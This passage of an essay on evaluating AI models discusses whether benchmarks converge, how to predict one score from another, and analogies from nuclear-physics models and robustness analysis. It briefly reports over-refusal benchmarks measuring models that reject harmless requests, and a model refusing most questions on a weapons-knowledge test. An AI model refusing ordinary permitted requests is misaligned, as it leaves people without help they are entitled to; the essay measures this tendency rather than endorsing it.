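For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict answers they had held back. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions. The improvement below is measured in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

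| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both with the same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

One ability therefore describes a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark at least as well as it describes two reasoning benchmarks. The last row covers over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests. Over-refusal benchmarks were designed to catch a failure that refusal benchmarks miss, and the large gain suggests that they do. However, the formula cannot represent one ability that raises one score and lowers the other, as general caution would. The two kinds of benchmark may therefore be measuring the same tendency but scoring it in opposite directions.

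These findings affect what counts as a good explanation of a conflict. Among these 53 models, those that did well on knowledge benchmarks nearly always did well on reasoning benchmarks too. A model that does well on the first and badly on the second is therefore unusual, and the gap needs a more specific explanation than that knowledge and reasoning are different abilities. By contrast, there is little reason to expect two bias benchmarks to agree about a model.

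Capability labels discriminate so poorly partly because some models are better at almost everything. Kearns studied 19 groups of tasks on a public leaderboard and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between them. After he removed the effect of model size, it fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the overlap, but larger training sets and better methods could also improve many scores at once. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor but suggest that future work should. Removing it might make distinct abilities easier to see.

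### When the format matters more than the concept

Some bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, which allows a comparison close to the one Campbell and Fiske had in mind. If these benchmarks measure gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with correlations within a benchmark higher by 0.72 on average. A model's "gender bias" score therefore depends heavily on which benchmark produced it.

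They also examined the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which use multiple choice, short answers that must match a key, or free answers marked by an AI judge. They used a regression to estimate how well a shared concept and a shared format each predict the correlation between two benchmarks. Format was about twice as good a predictor as concept, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138. When they distinguished only between AI judges and everything else, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for concept.

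The second regression is weaker evidence than it appears. Every benchmark in it that used an AI judge was a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark, SGBench-mcq, did not use one. This makes it hard to tell whether the judged benchmarks resemble each other because of the judge or because they all test refusal. SGBench-mcq is the most useful evidence, since its results resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests, but it is only one benchmark. The evidence from gender and race scores is better because it involves several benchmarks and does not depend on judges.

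### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

The same correlations can show that a benchmark is mislabeled. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or just reasoning badly.

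BBQ provides an accuracy score and a separate bias score. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). To check the method, they applied the same test to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and it fitted its own label much better than any capability label.

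This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias result from the study's benchmarks that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. High BBQ accuracy is compatible with a bad result on another bias test, because a model may be good at spotting unanswerable questions and still treat people differently when it assesses job or loan applications.

A low score can be just as misleading about the ability being tested. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 questions in a sample of 1,000 from the benchmark's 3,668. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model could not have scored above 33.4% however much it knew.

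### When tests of one concept should disagree

Desai and colleagues warn against treating every weak correlation as a sign of a bad benchmark, because some constructs have several dimensions. For example, the Apgar score summarises a newborn's condition from five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. These signs need not correlate, and dropping those that don't would make the score worse.

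Privacy may be a construct with several components. One of the two privacy benchmarks in the study tests whether a model reveals people's email addresses. The other compares a model's judgements of how sensitive information is with human judgements. A model could leak addresses it has memorised and still judge sensitivity well. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed were meant to measure constructs with several components, so many other labels probably cover different abilities too.

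The opposite mistake is to explain away every disagreement between benchmarks by adding another dimension of ability. A claim that there are several dimensions is more convincing if the benchmarks' makers named them in advance and if tests of the same dimension agree with each other. Most benchmark papers are too vague about what their benchmarks measure to allow this check. The labels in the study were also partly the researchers' own, and a different grouping might have produced more agreement.

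Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Eight of their nine findings held in both groups, so the main results do not depend on the older models. The gap between capability and safety labels was wider among the newer models. The study covers only tasks with a single question and reply, so it offers no direct evidence about benchmarks for agents.

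### Comparing rankings on one narrow skill

Broad labels such as "reasoning" cover many tasks, so benchmarks may agree more when the skill is more specific. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for investigating this. A user describes a skill, such as solving puzzles, and the tool finds relevant test items in a collection of about 70,000 from more than 20 sets of benchmarks.

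The researchers chose skills that already had a dedicated benchmark. For each skill, they ran eight models on that benchmark and on the items the tool had found, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. To calculate τ, take the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. Eight models make 28 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 19 and disagree on 9, τ is (19 − 9) / 28, or about 0.36.

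Small sets of items produce unstable rankings, which lowers τ even when both sets measure the same skill. Diddee and colleagues allowed for this by drawing equally small samples from the dedicated benchmark and checking how well those samples reproduced its full ranking. They counted disagreement against convergence only when it exceeded the disagreement between those samples and the full ranking. They also left out any skill for which human reviewers did not find the retrieved items at least partly relevant.

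For some skills, the two rankings agreed about as well as the sample size allowed. For others they differed greatly, and sometimes the order was partly reversed. On questions about Hinduism, the models that did best on a multiple-choice test of facts about the gods could come close to last on items that asked them to complete a passage. From the items themselves, the researchers identified three causes:

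- The items rewarded different kinds of success, as in the Hinduism example.
- The same words described different tasks. "Solving puzzles" covered both counting coloured objects on a desk and advising a beginner on crosswords.
- One set asked for a skill directly and the other put it in a practical setting, such as writing a short program compared with helping someone in a job interview.

Two unrelated rankings of only eight models would have a τ at least as far from zero as 0.36 more than a quarter of the time. The three causes also come from reading examples, not from changing one feature and rerunning the models, so they are better as a list of things to look for than as proof of why any particular pair of benchmarks disagrees.

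Diddee and colleagues also used the tool to see which parts of a skill the benchmarks cover. When they searched for items about writing a function in Python, an AI judge rated 86.7% of the results fully relevant, compared with 28.6% for Java and 10% for Go. A keyword search produced the same pattern, so the semantic search method probably did not cause it. A model's "programming" score may therefore mostly measure its ability in Python, and a firm that finds the model poor at Go has not contradicted that score.

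### From many models to one

These correlations describe groups of models, but a reader with two conflicting scores is usually interested in a single model. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, the reader can use a model's score on the first to estimate its score on the second, though not every model will do equally well on both.

We can predict a model's score on one benchmark from its score on another by expressing each score as a distance from the average of other models, in standard deviations (the typical distance of a score from the average). If x is the model's position on the first benchmark and r is the correlation between the two benchmarks, its expected position on the second is r × x. Individual models scatter around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

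Suppose many other models have taken the two data-analysis tests. They average 73% on the table questions and 38% on the reports, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.8.

- Position on the table questions: (88 − 73) / 10 = 1.5 above average
- Expected position on the reports: 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 above average, or 50%
- Usual scatter: √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, or 6 points
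- Actual position on the reports: (35 − 38) / 10 = 0.3 below average
- Shortfall: (1.2 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 2.5 times the usual scatter

The model's two scores are 53 points apart, but most of that gap is expected. The average model scores 35 points lower on the reports than on the first test, and a model that follows the usual pattern would have a gap of 38 points. The remaining 15 points are surprising because, if the scatter follows a normal curve, fewer than 1% of models with this score on the first test would score this low on the second.

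The calculation does not show which score is wrong, or whether either is. It can also be run in reverse. A model 0.3 below average on the reports should be about 0.24 below average on the table questions, and this model scored above that by 2.9 times the usual scatter. The evaluators might have given the model a poor harness for the reports, or it might have seen the table questions in training. It might also really be good at one task and bad at the other.

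A correlation of 0.8 also doesn't establish that the tests measure data analysis, since general ability or a shared format could produce it too. But the shortfall does show that this model departs from a pattern most others follow, so an explanation that applies equally to every model, such as "reports are harder", is not enough.

The result also depends heavily on the correlation. The table repeats the calculation for the same two scores.

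| Correlation | Expected position | Usual scatter | Shortfall, in multiples of the scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.35 above average | 0.44 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 above average | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 above average | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 above average | 0.95 | 0.8 |

At a correlation of 0.3, which is typical of benchmarks that barely converge, the two scores are unremarkable. A correlation of 0.8 estimated from only 30 models has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.90, and across that range the same shortfall could be almost anything from ordinary to extreme. Someone who searches for striking cases also needs a stricter standard. Among 53 models that all follow the pattern, there is about a 48% chance that at least one will be 2.5 or more times the usual scatter above or below its expected score.

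Even a precise correlation calculated from last year's models might not hold for a new model trained in a new way. Kearns doubts that language models form a stable population like the people who take psychological tests. Companies tend to release only the models that did well in their own trials, and the models in use change quickly. The safest comparison group is recent models of similar size, tested under the same conditions, though there may not be many of them.

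If the model has taken tests of another ability in the same two formats, evaluators can apply Campbell and Fiske's idea directly. Suppose it scores 1.4 standard deviations above average on multiple-choice law questions and 0.2 below average on written legal reports. The gap between formats then appears in both subjects, and the likely explanation is something that both kinds of report require, such as handling long files. If it instead scores 1.3 above average on the legal reports, it can clearly write a good report, and the evaluators should look for a cause in the data-analysis reports themselves.

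## Judging whether results are complementary: rival models in physics

Two results may still disagree after evaluators have ruled out errors, scoring differences and weak elicitation. Evaluators then have to decide whether the results are complementary or whether they leave the capability claim unsupported. Physicists are familiar with a similar problem, because they often use several scientific models of the same thing that cannot all be accurate.

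A scientific model, as distinct from an AI model, is a simplified description of something in the world, often written as equations. Researchers use it to explain or predict how that thing behaves. Sometimes two models of the same thing both predict well but assign it incompatible properties. Philosophers call this the problem of inconsistent models.

Scientific realists take a theory's success as a sign that it is at least roughly true, so they face a difficulty when two successful models of the same thing contradict each other, because they cannot believe both. Instrumentalists avoid this difficulty by regarding models only as tools for calculation, but they give up on learning from the models what the thing is like.

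Rival models need to be reconciled only when they are about equally successful. *Perspectival modeling* (Massimi, 2018) gives the example of Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the planets, which nobody needs to reconcile with Copernicus's Sun-centred one because Ptolemy's did not predict as well.

### The nucleus as a drop and as a set of shells

An atomic nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which physicists call nucleons. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid and ignores the motion of individual nucleons. In the shell model, each nucleon has its own orbit, and the orbits form groups called shells.

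The two models are good for different things. According to Berkeley Lab, the liquid drop model has successfully described how a nucleus changes shape and splits. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model* says the liquid drop model can't explain quantum properties such as a nucleus's spin and magnetism.

The liquid drop model also gives an estimate of the binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart into separate nucleons. For a nucleus with Z protons, N neutrons and A nucleons in total, the formula is

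B = 15.75A − 17.8A^(2/3) − 0.711Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.7(N − Z)²/A + 11.18/√A.

The coefficients, in millions of electronvolts (MeV), are a common textbook set that physicists chose to fit measurements of nuclei. The last term applies when Z and N are both even, and is zero when only one of them is even. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons.

| Contribution | Calculation | MeV |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction between neighbouring nucleons | 15.75 × 208 | +3,276.0 |
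| Fewer neighbours at the surface | 17.8 × 208^(2/3) | −624.9 |
| Electrical repulsion between protons | 0.711 × 82² / 208^(1/3) | −806.9 |
| Unequal numbers of protons and neutrons | 23.7 × 44² / 208 | −220.6 |
| Pairing of like nucleons | 11.18 / √208 | +0.8 |
| Total | | 1,624.4 |

The measured binding energy for lead is 1,636.4 MeV, so the estimate is 12 MeV, or 0.7%, too low. For uranium-238, the formula gives 1,804.2 MeV, which is 2.5 MeV above the measured 1,801.7. Some textbooks write Z(Z − 1) instead of Z² in the repulsion term. With the same coefficients, that raises both estimates by about 10 MeV and removes most of the error for lead. But in both versions, the measured value minus the estimate is about 15 MeV greater for lead than for uranium.

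Nuclei are unusually stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons. Physicists call these the magic numbers, and lead-208 is special because it has a magic number of both. Nothing in the liquid drop formula distinguishes these numbers from others. In the shell model, they are the numbers that fill a shell, so the next nucleon has to start a new shell, where the nucleus holds it less tightly.

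The effect is clearest in the energy needed to remove one neutron from lead nuclei of different sizes.

| Neutrons in the nucleus | Liquid drop formula (MeV) | Measured (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 | 7.23 | 8.09 |
| 125 | 5.52 | 6.74 |
| 126 | 6.92 | 7.37 |
| 127 | 5.23 | 3.94 |

The liquid drop formula predicts that the energy will fall by about 1.7 MeV between 124 and 125 neutrons, and by the same amount between 126 and 127. The measured falls are 1.35 and 3.43 MeV, so the formula is roughly right until the shell is full, and then it predicts only half of the fall. This comparison hardly depends on the version of the repulsion term, because it involves only the differences between neighbouring nuclei.

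Other measurements support the same numbers. According to lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Physics, magic nuclei are relatively abundant, seldom capture neutrons, and take a lot of energy to excite.

Physicists can combine the models by starting from the liquid drop energy and adding a correction for the shells. This improves the predictions but does not remove the conflict between the two descriptions. The largest term in the liquid drop formula comes from the attraction between neighbouring nucleons, whereas the shell model's basic assumption, according to the Max Planck slides, is that interactions between nucleons can be neglected.

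The physicist David Inglis accepted this situation, writing in *Nuclear models* (1969) that each model is a simplification that can be useful "in appropriate circumstances". The textbook *Introduction To Nuclear And Particle Physics* likewise warns that most nuclear models were meant to explain only limited aspects of the data.

### Why many models of turbulence cause less trouble

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in 2011 that having many models is harmless in some fields but a problem in nuclear physics. Her example of the harmless kind is turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid. A single set of equations, the Navier–Stokes equations, describes how fluids flow, but solving them for every small eddy usually takes too much computing power. Some engineers therefore calculate only the average flow, while others follow the large eddies and approximate the small ones.

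Two turbulence models may give different figures for the drag on a wing. Engineers can explain the difference because they know which parts of the flow each model approximates. Lisciandra and Korbmacher (2021), in *Multiple models, one explanation*, cite Morrison's turbulence models as an example of models whose assumptions are different but fundamentally compatible.

They also cite her count of more than 30 mutually inconsistent models of the nucleus. These do not come from a common set of equations in the same way, and they disagree about basic matters, such as whether nucleons move independently. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a classical object, like a drop of water, though physicists know that it obeys quantum mechanics. The shell model is quantum, but it sometimes fails where the cruder model predicts correctly. So nobody can say that the shell model is the true description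 and the liquid drop model is a rough approximation to it.

### Models as perspectives

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, tried to justify having many models of one thing by comparing them to colour vision. The colours we see depend on both the world and our eyes, and an animal with different eyes would see the same scene differently without either view being wrong. Giere held that scientific knowledge likewise always comes from a particular perspective, a view called perspectivism. He preferred to call a model similar to its target in the ways that matter for some purpose, rather than true.

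The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* describes his example of brain scans. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. Doctors choose between them based on what they need to know.

The brain example is easier than the nucleus, since a brain can have both a structure and a pattern of activity. Morrison objected that a nucleus cannot be both a classical fluid and a quantum system, so calling the models "perspectives" does not make them compatible. Each model succeeds only with certain kinds of evidence, and physicists use it where it works. In her view, perspectivism about the nucleus is "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism".

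The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her argument assumes the nucleus has definite properties whatever model we use, which Giere would probably have denied. But if there is no fact about what the nucleus is like apart from the models, it is hard to say what makes them all models of the same thing.

Alexander Rueger suggested that apparently conflicting models can all be factual because they describe relational properties, which a thing has only in relation to something else. A tower can look tall from the street and small from a plane without contradiction. Rueger applied this idea to models of fluids, which seem to give the fluid incompatible properties but really describe how it appears from different perspectives.

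Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, builds on Rueger's idea but argues that it makes perspectivism unnecessary. A partial description can be true without qualification. An accurate description of the front of a house, for example, is true wherever one stands, and it is compatible with an accurate description of the back.

Where descriptions really do seem to clash, Chakravartty argues that most scientific properties are dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water that already holds as much salt as it can. Salt has a single disposition that shows itself only in some conditions. This is a fact for everyone, so we do not conclude that salt is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another. Similarly, physicists model water as a continuous medium to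 explain how it flows, and as a collection of particles to explain how a chemical spreads through it. Each model shows what water tends to do in one kind of situation.

Chemists can explain why salt stops dissolving, but Chakravartty does not require such an explanation. He counts the fact that light behaves like a wave in some experiments as knowledge of light, even if nobody can explain why it does.

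His account works well for behaviour. A nucleus behaves like a drop when it splits, and it holds its 127th neutron loosely, and both facts are true from every perspective. Morrison could accept this and still object that we do not know what sort of object behaves in these ways. The account is also very permissive. No two tests are exactly alike, so any two results can count as dispositions shown in different circumstances. Saying only that salt dissolves on some occasions and not on others avoids contradiction but does not explain why the occasions differ.

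### Models that explore what is possible

Massimi defends a form of perspectivism against the kind of objection Morrison raises. She argues that the objection depends on a strict realism, in which an accurate model must match essential properties of the thing it represents. Under that realism, the models conflict because they give two accounts of what a nucleus fundamentally is. But someone who uses the liquid drop model to understand how fission releases energy need not believe that a nucleus is essentially a fluid.

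She also points to a group of models that scientists use to explore possibilities rather than to describe what exists. Her examples come from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, where physicists look for undiscovered particles predicted by the theory of supersymmetry. One version of the theory has 19 adjustable quantities, with far too many combinations of values to check them all. In 2015, physicists working with the accelerator's ATLAS detector selected 310,327 combinations from a pool of 500 million.

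Each combination gives a different list of particles and masses. In one, a hypothetical particle called the Higgsino has a mass of 2,800 GeV, a unit physicists use for particle masses, and in another its mass is 4,000 GeV. They cannot both be right, but the physicists do not claim that either is. They compare the combinations with data from the accelerator and exclude those that do not fit. Massimi says that even excluding every possibility would count as progress.

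She says models like these have three distinguishing features: there are several of them, each is only a partial account, and they work together. Physicists learn little from ruling out one combination, but much more from seeing which regions of the whole set have not been ruled out.

This is a convincing account of the search for new particles, but it fits the nucleus less well. Nuclear physicists already accept that nuclei exist, and they use the liquid drop model to calculate their properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that Massimi's account would be quite narrow if it covered only models that scientists use to rule out possibilities. Her point about essential properties is more helpful for the nucleus because it lets a realist believe part of a model without believing all of it, though the realist must still say which part.

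### What inconsistent models can have in common

Lisciandra and Korbmacher compare these earlier solutions to a mosaic, in which each model supplies one tile of a larger picture. These solutions don't help when models conflict about the same part of the picture, as when several climate models give different forecasts of the same quantity. Lisciandra and Korbmacher propose looking for a structure that the models share despite their different assumptions.

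Their example is international trade. Economists have found that trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them, much as gravity does with mass and distance. Several theories of trade lead to this "gravity equation", although they disagree about why countries trade. In the theory of Anderson and van Wincoop, countries specialise in different goods and consumers everywhere want variety. In the theory of Eaton and Kortum, countries differ in how efficiently they produce each good.

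A simplified form of the equation is

trade = k × (size of economy 1) × (size of economy 2) × (cost of trading)^(−5),

where k stands for everything else. The exponent of −5 is only an illustration. If the cost of trading rises by 10% and nothing else changes, trade is multiplied by 1.1^(−5), or 0.62, so it falls by 38%. In Anderson and van Wincoop's theory, the exponent reflects how readily consumers switch between goods, and in Eaton and Kortum's it reflects how much productivity varies. An economist can predict the fall of 38% without deciding which theory is right.

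Lisciandra and Korbmacher conclude that models can together provide an explanation of the form "other things being equal, if this shared structure holds, so does this result". For instance, Arkolakis and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, a large class of trade models implies the same gains from trade if their gravity equations have the same numbers.

This claim is about what information the models share, and Lisciandra and Korbmacher do not argue that sharing information makes it true. Philosophers disagree about whether agreement between models can confirm a result the way agreement between experiments does, and Dethier lists some on both sides. Shared structure also makes it harder to choose between theories, because data that fit the gravity equation support all the theories that lead to it and cannot show which one is correct.

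Lisciandra and Korbmacher do not claim to have solved the problem for the nucleus, where Morrison believed the models succeed because of their conflicting assumptions. One possible common core comes from a philosophical paper, *Models of the Nucleus: Incompatible Things, Compatible Processes*. It argues that experiments support conclusions about processes in the nucleus, but not about what sort of thing the nucleus is. If that is right, physicists can believe that a nucleus stretches and splits, and that its shells fill up, without believing that it is literally a drop or a set of shells.

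### Four tests of complementarity

The physics suggests four questions to ask when two evaluations of an AI model disagree:

- Do the evaluators know the conditions under which they obtained each result?
- Can they explain why those conditions led to different results?
- Does their explanation correctly predict results that they had not yet seen?
- Is there a core claim that all the results support?

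The model that found 90% of the security flaws on single pages of code found 40% in whole programs. The conditions are clear, and an obvious explanation is that the model recognises flaws but often fails to find the right page. So far this explanation is only plausible, because the flaws in the whole programs might also be harder.

The evaluators can test the two explanations by showing the model only the page of each whole program that contains the flaw. The score should rise from 40% to about 90% if searching is the whole problem, but stay near 40% if the flaws themselves are harder. A score of 65% would mean that removing the search closes half of the 50-point gap, and the evaluators would need another explanation for the rest. This test assumes that a single page contains enough information to recognise the flaw.

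If the score does rise to about 90%, the results are complementary, and both support the conclusion that the model can recognise most of these flaws when it sees the relevant page.

Results from gender bias benchmarks do much worse on these tests for complementarity. Desai and colleagues found that a model's score depends heavily on which benchmark produced it. The evaluators know which questions each benchmark contains, but that does not explain why the results differ, and the scores have no obvious shared core. Describing each benchmark as a different perspective on gender bias would not explain the disagreement either.

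The table compares these cases with the physics.

| Case | Conditions known? | Difference explained? | Explanation predicts new results? | Common core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of turbulence | Yes | Yes, by what each model approximates | Yes, within known limits | Yes, the Navier–Stokes equations |
| Liquid drop and shell models | Mostly | Partly, by full shells | Yes, in several kinds of measurement | Disputed |
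| Flaws on pages and in whole programs | Yes | Perhaps, by the need to search | Only if the new test succeeds | Yes, if the new test succeeds |
| Two gender-bias benchmarks | Partly | No | No explanation to test | None found |

The four answers do not matter equally. Stated conditions are the minimum, because without them nobody can tell what each result measures. An explanation is also necessary, and a new prediction is the best evidence that it wasn't invented just to fit the two known scores. "The second benchmark is harder" doesn't count as an explanation, because it only restates that the score was lower.

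Results can be complementary without a common core. Physicists would have good reason to use the liquid drop model for fission and the shell model for magic numbers even if the two had nothing in common, but they would then have no general account of the nucleus. Similarly, an evaluator who finds no common core can make a separate claim for each set of conditions, but has no support for a claim that covers both.

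A core can also be too weak to be useful. Scores of 90% and 40% both support the claim that a model finds at least a third of the security flaws on each test, but that doesn't help a firm that needs to find nearly all of them.

An explanation for one AI model's score can pass the prediction test on a different model. OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on a harness that discarded the model's reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra later scored far higher with a harness that kept its reasoning.

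### A score is a measurement

The comparison with physics has an obvious weakness because a benchmark score is not a scientific model. The liquid drop model describes the nucleus, so it can be false and can contradict another description. A score of 40% records the share of answers that passed a test, and does not by itself describe the AI model's abilities.

The counterpart of a scientific model is an explanation of the scores, such as "the model recognises flaws but searches badly". Such explanations can contradict each other. The scores are more like the measured binding energies of lead and uranium, which any model of the nucleus has to fit.

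Scientific instruments might seem a better comparison for benchmarks. Chakravartty quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who says that a measurement of something shows "how it appears in that particular measurement set-up", not directly what it is like. Light and electron microscopes produce very different pictures of a cell, yet both can show that it contains certain structures. An evaluator with two scores is in a similar situation.

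But scientists understand their instruments far better than evaluators understand benchmarks. A doctor knows why a PET scan shows activity and a CAT scan shows structure, because physicists can explain how gamma rays and X-rays produce the images. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes an AI model pass one set of questions and fail another. So evaluators cannot assume that two benchmarks reveal different aspects of an ability just because their scores differ. They have to check by examining the scores and running new tests.

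Benchmarks are measurements rather than models, but the requirement to state conditions still applies to them, as does Chakravartty's idea of dispositions. That idea suits benchmarks better than it suits nuclear models. "This model repairs 62% of the bugs when it can retry" describes a disposition in certain circumstances and involves no theory of what the AI model is like inside. The need for an explanation that makes new predictions also applies, and it matters more for benchmarks because there is no theory of the instrument to rely on.

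Massimi's account applies only to the explanations for the scores. Evaluators can treat "the model searches badly", "the flaws are harder" and "the model has seen the single pages before" as possibilities to rule out, much as the physicists at CERN treat their combinations of masses. Both are worth considering before anyone believes them. The scores are not possibilities, so evaluators cannot choose between them in this way.

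The idea of a common core changes more when applied to evaluation scores. Two trade theories share a structure because the same equation follows from both sets of assumptions. Scores have no assumptions to derive anything from, so their common core has to be a claim about the AI model that every score supports. Evaluators should also check that the scores don't agree merely because of a method effect.

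Physicists keep the liquid drop model, although they know that a nucleus is not a classical fluid, because the model's simplifications are deliberate and it still makes good predictions. This usual defence of false models does not apply to scores. A score that is too low because a hosting company returned empty replies has neither of these merits, so the evaluator should correct or discard it rather than describe it as another perspective on the AI model.

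Morrison's charge of instrumentalism is less damaging for some users of benchmarks than for physicists. A firm that wants to know whether an AI model can check single pages of code may need only a score that predicts success at that job. It can use the 90% score without a view of the model's underlying ability, as long as its pages resemble those in the test. A regulator who has to judge what the model could do with new kinds of programs can't rely on this resemblance, and needs an explanation of the scores that holds beyond the two tests.

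## Weighing discordant evidence: robustness and climate models

An evaluator who doubts one benchmark score can look for results from other tests. If several methods with different flaws give the same answer, that answer is less likely to come from a flaw in any one of them. Philosophers call a result robust if it holds across several methods or models with different assumptions. Often, though, the evaluator has discordant evidence, meaning that different methods support conflicting conclusions about the same hypothesis.

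Climate scientists regularly face both situations. They have only one planet to observe, so they rely on dozens of computer models as well as temperature records and traces of past climates.

### Agreement among imperfect models

The biologist Richard Levins made an early case for robustness in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). A faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore simplify, and then can't be sure whether a result reflects the biology or the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify other things differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that when such models lead to similar results, those results are less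 likely to come from any one model's simplifications.

The philosopher William Wimsatt wrote in 1981 that all uses of robustness share one aim, "the distinguishing of the real from the illusory". *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) quotes this and uses models of predators and prey to show how the reasoning works.

In the simplest of these models, prey multiply at rate r and predators die at rate m. The number a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. Both populations rise and fall in an endless cycle around these averages:

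predators = r / a, prey = m / (ab).

A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. On average, the predators become rarer and the prey more common, even though the pesticide kills prey too. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle. To test whether the principle is robust, they change the model, for instance by adding a limit on how many prey the land can feed.

The table uses invented numbers, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.1. The pesticide lowers r from 1.0 to 0.8 and raises m from 0.5 to 0.7. In the second model, the land can feed at most 1,000 prey.

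| Model | Average predators, before and after | Average prey, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest model | 50, then 40 | 250, then 350 |
| With a limit on prey | 37.5, then 26 | 250, then 350 |

The Volterra principle holds in both models, but the endless cycle disappears once there is any limit on the prey. A biologist should therefore suspect that the cycle is a product of the first model's simplifications.

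Weisberg stresses that the robust result is conditional. If the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey, then a pesticide will favour the prey, other things being equal. Biologists still have to observe a real population to find out whether it meets the condition.

### Whether agreement among models is evidence

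The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not itself evidence, because nobody has observed anything new. In Weisberg's account of their argument, modellers either know that at least one of their models is true, know that all of them are false, or don't know either way. Agreement guarantees a true result only if at least one model is true. But biologists use robustness precisely because all their models are simplified and therefore false, and false models can agree on a false result.

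Levins replied that he had never meant robustness to replace observation. Biologists use observation both to choose the assumptions that the models share and to test the models' predictions.

A more recent reply comes from Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, who offers two rules for what modellers should conclude from a new derivation:

- If they derive a result from a new set of assumptions, they should become more confident that the result depends on each assumption in that set.
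- If they derive the result without some assumption, they should conclude that the result does not depend on it.

For example, the original predator model assumes that prey can't hide. As long as every derivation includes this assumption, the Volterra principle might depend on it. Once modellers derive the principle with prey that can hide, they can rule out that dependence and be more confident that the principle depends on how the two species control each other's numbers.

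When a result holds without a particular assumption, how much researchers learn depends on how seriously they had suspected that assumption. They learn almost nothing if everybody already thought it irrelevant. The same should be true of benchmarks. Evaluators learn little if a score stays the same when the prompt changes from "Question:" to "Q:", but if it stays the same under a different harness, they have ruled out a common cause of misleading scores.

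In 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober challenged accounts of this kind. They argued that deriving a mathematical consequence can't raise its probability, because it is true whether or not anybody has derived it. Lehtinen answers that this would be right for someone who already knew every consequence of every assumption, but real modellers don't, so they can learn from a derivation.

However, Lehtinen concedes much of the original objection. His rules show what a result depends on, which is not in itself empirical evidence that the result is true. Agreement among models can contribute to such evidence only indirectly. Suppose several climate models reproduce the warming of the past century and forecast further warming. The measured warming supports the forecast if both results depend on the same parts of the models, such as the effect of carbon dioxide. It does not support the forecast if the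 forecast depends on a doubtful assumption about clouds that played no part in reproducing the past warming. Modellers therefore have to check the robustness of both results.

This seems a fair compromise, though it gives robustness a modest role. False assumptions that all the models share could still be producing the result. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes the same distinction between increased confidence and high confidence. High confidence would require showing that the result doesn't depend on any of the false assumptions.

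*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) compares agreement among models with agreement among experiments, which is easier to defend. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. One early explanation was that pollen has a sexual drive. Later experimenters saw the same motion in inorganic particles, which ruled out the sexual drive and made Einstein's explanation, that molecules were colliding with the grains, more likely. Einstein's hypothesis explains the observations directly, since moving molecules would make both kinds of particle jiggle.

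If several models of an epidemic predict that a vaccine will end it, the vaccine's real effect explains their agreement only if the models are good enough to reflect what the vaccine does. Whether they are good enough is part of what the modellers wanted to know.

A benchmark run is more like an experiment in this respect, because the AI model's own behaviour helps to produce the score. Orzack and Sober's objection is therefore less of a problem for benchmarks than for models of predators or the climate. Evaluators still have to ask whether several benchmarks agree because of the AI model's ability or because of a shared flaw.

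### How much a second test adds

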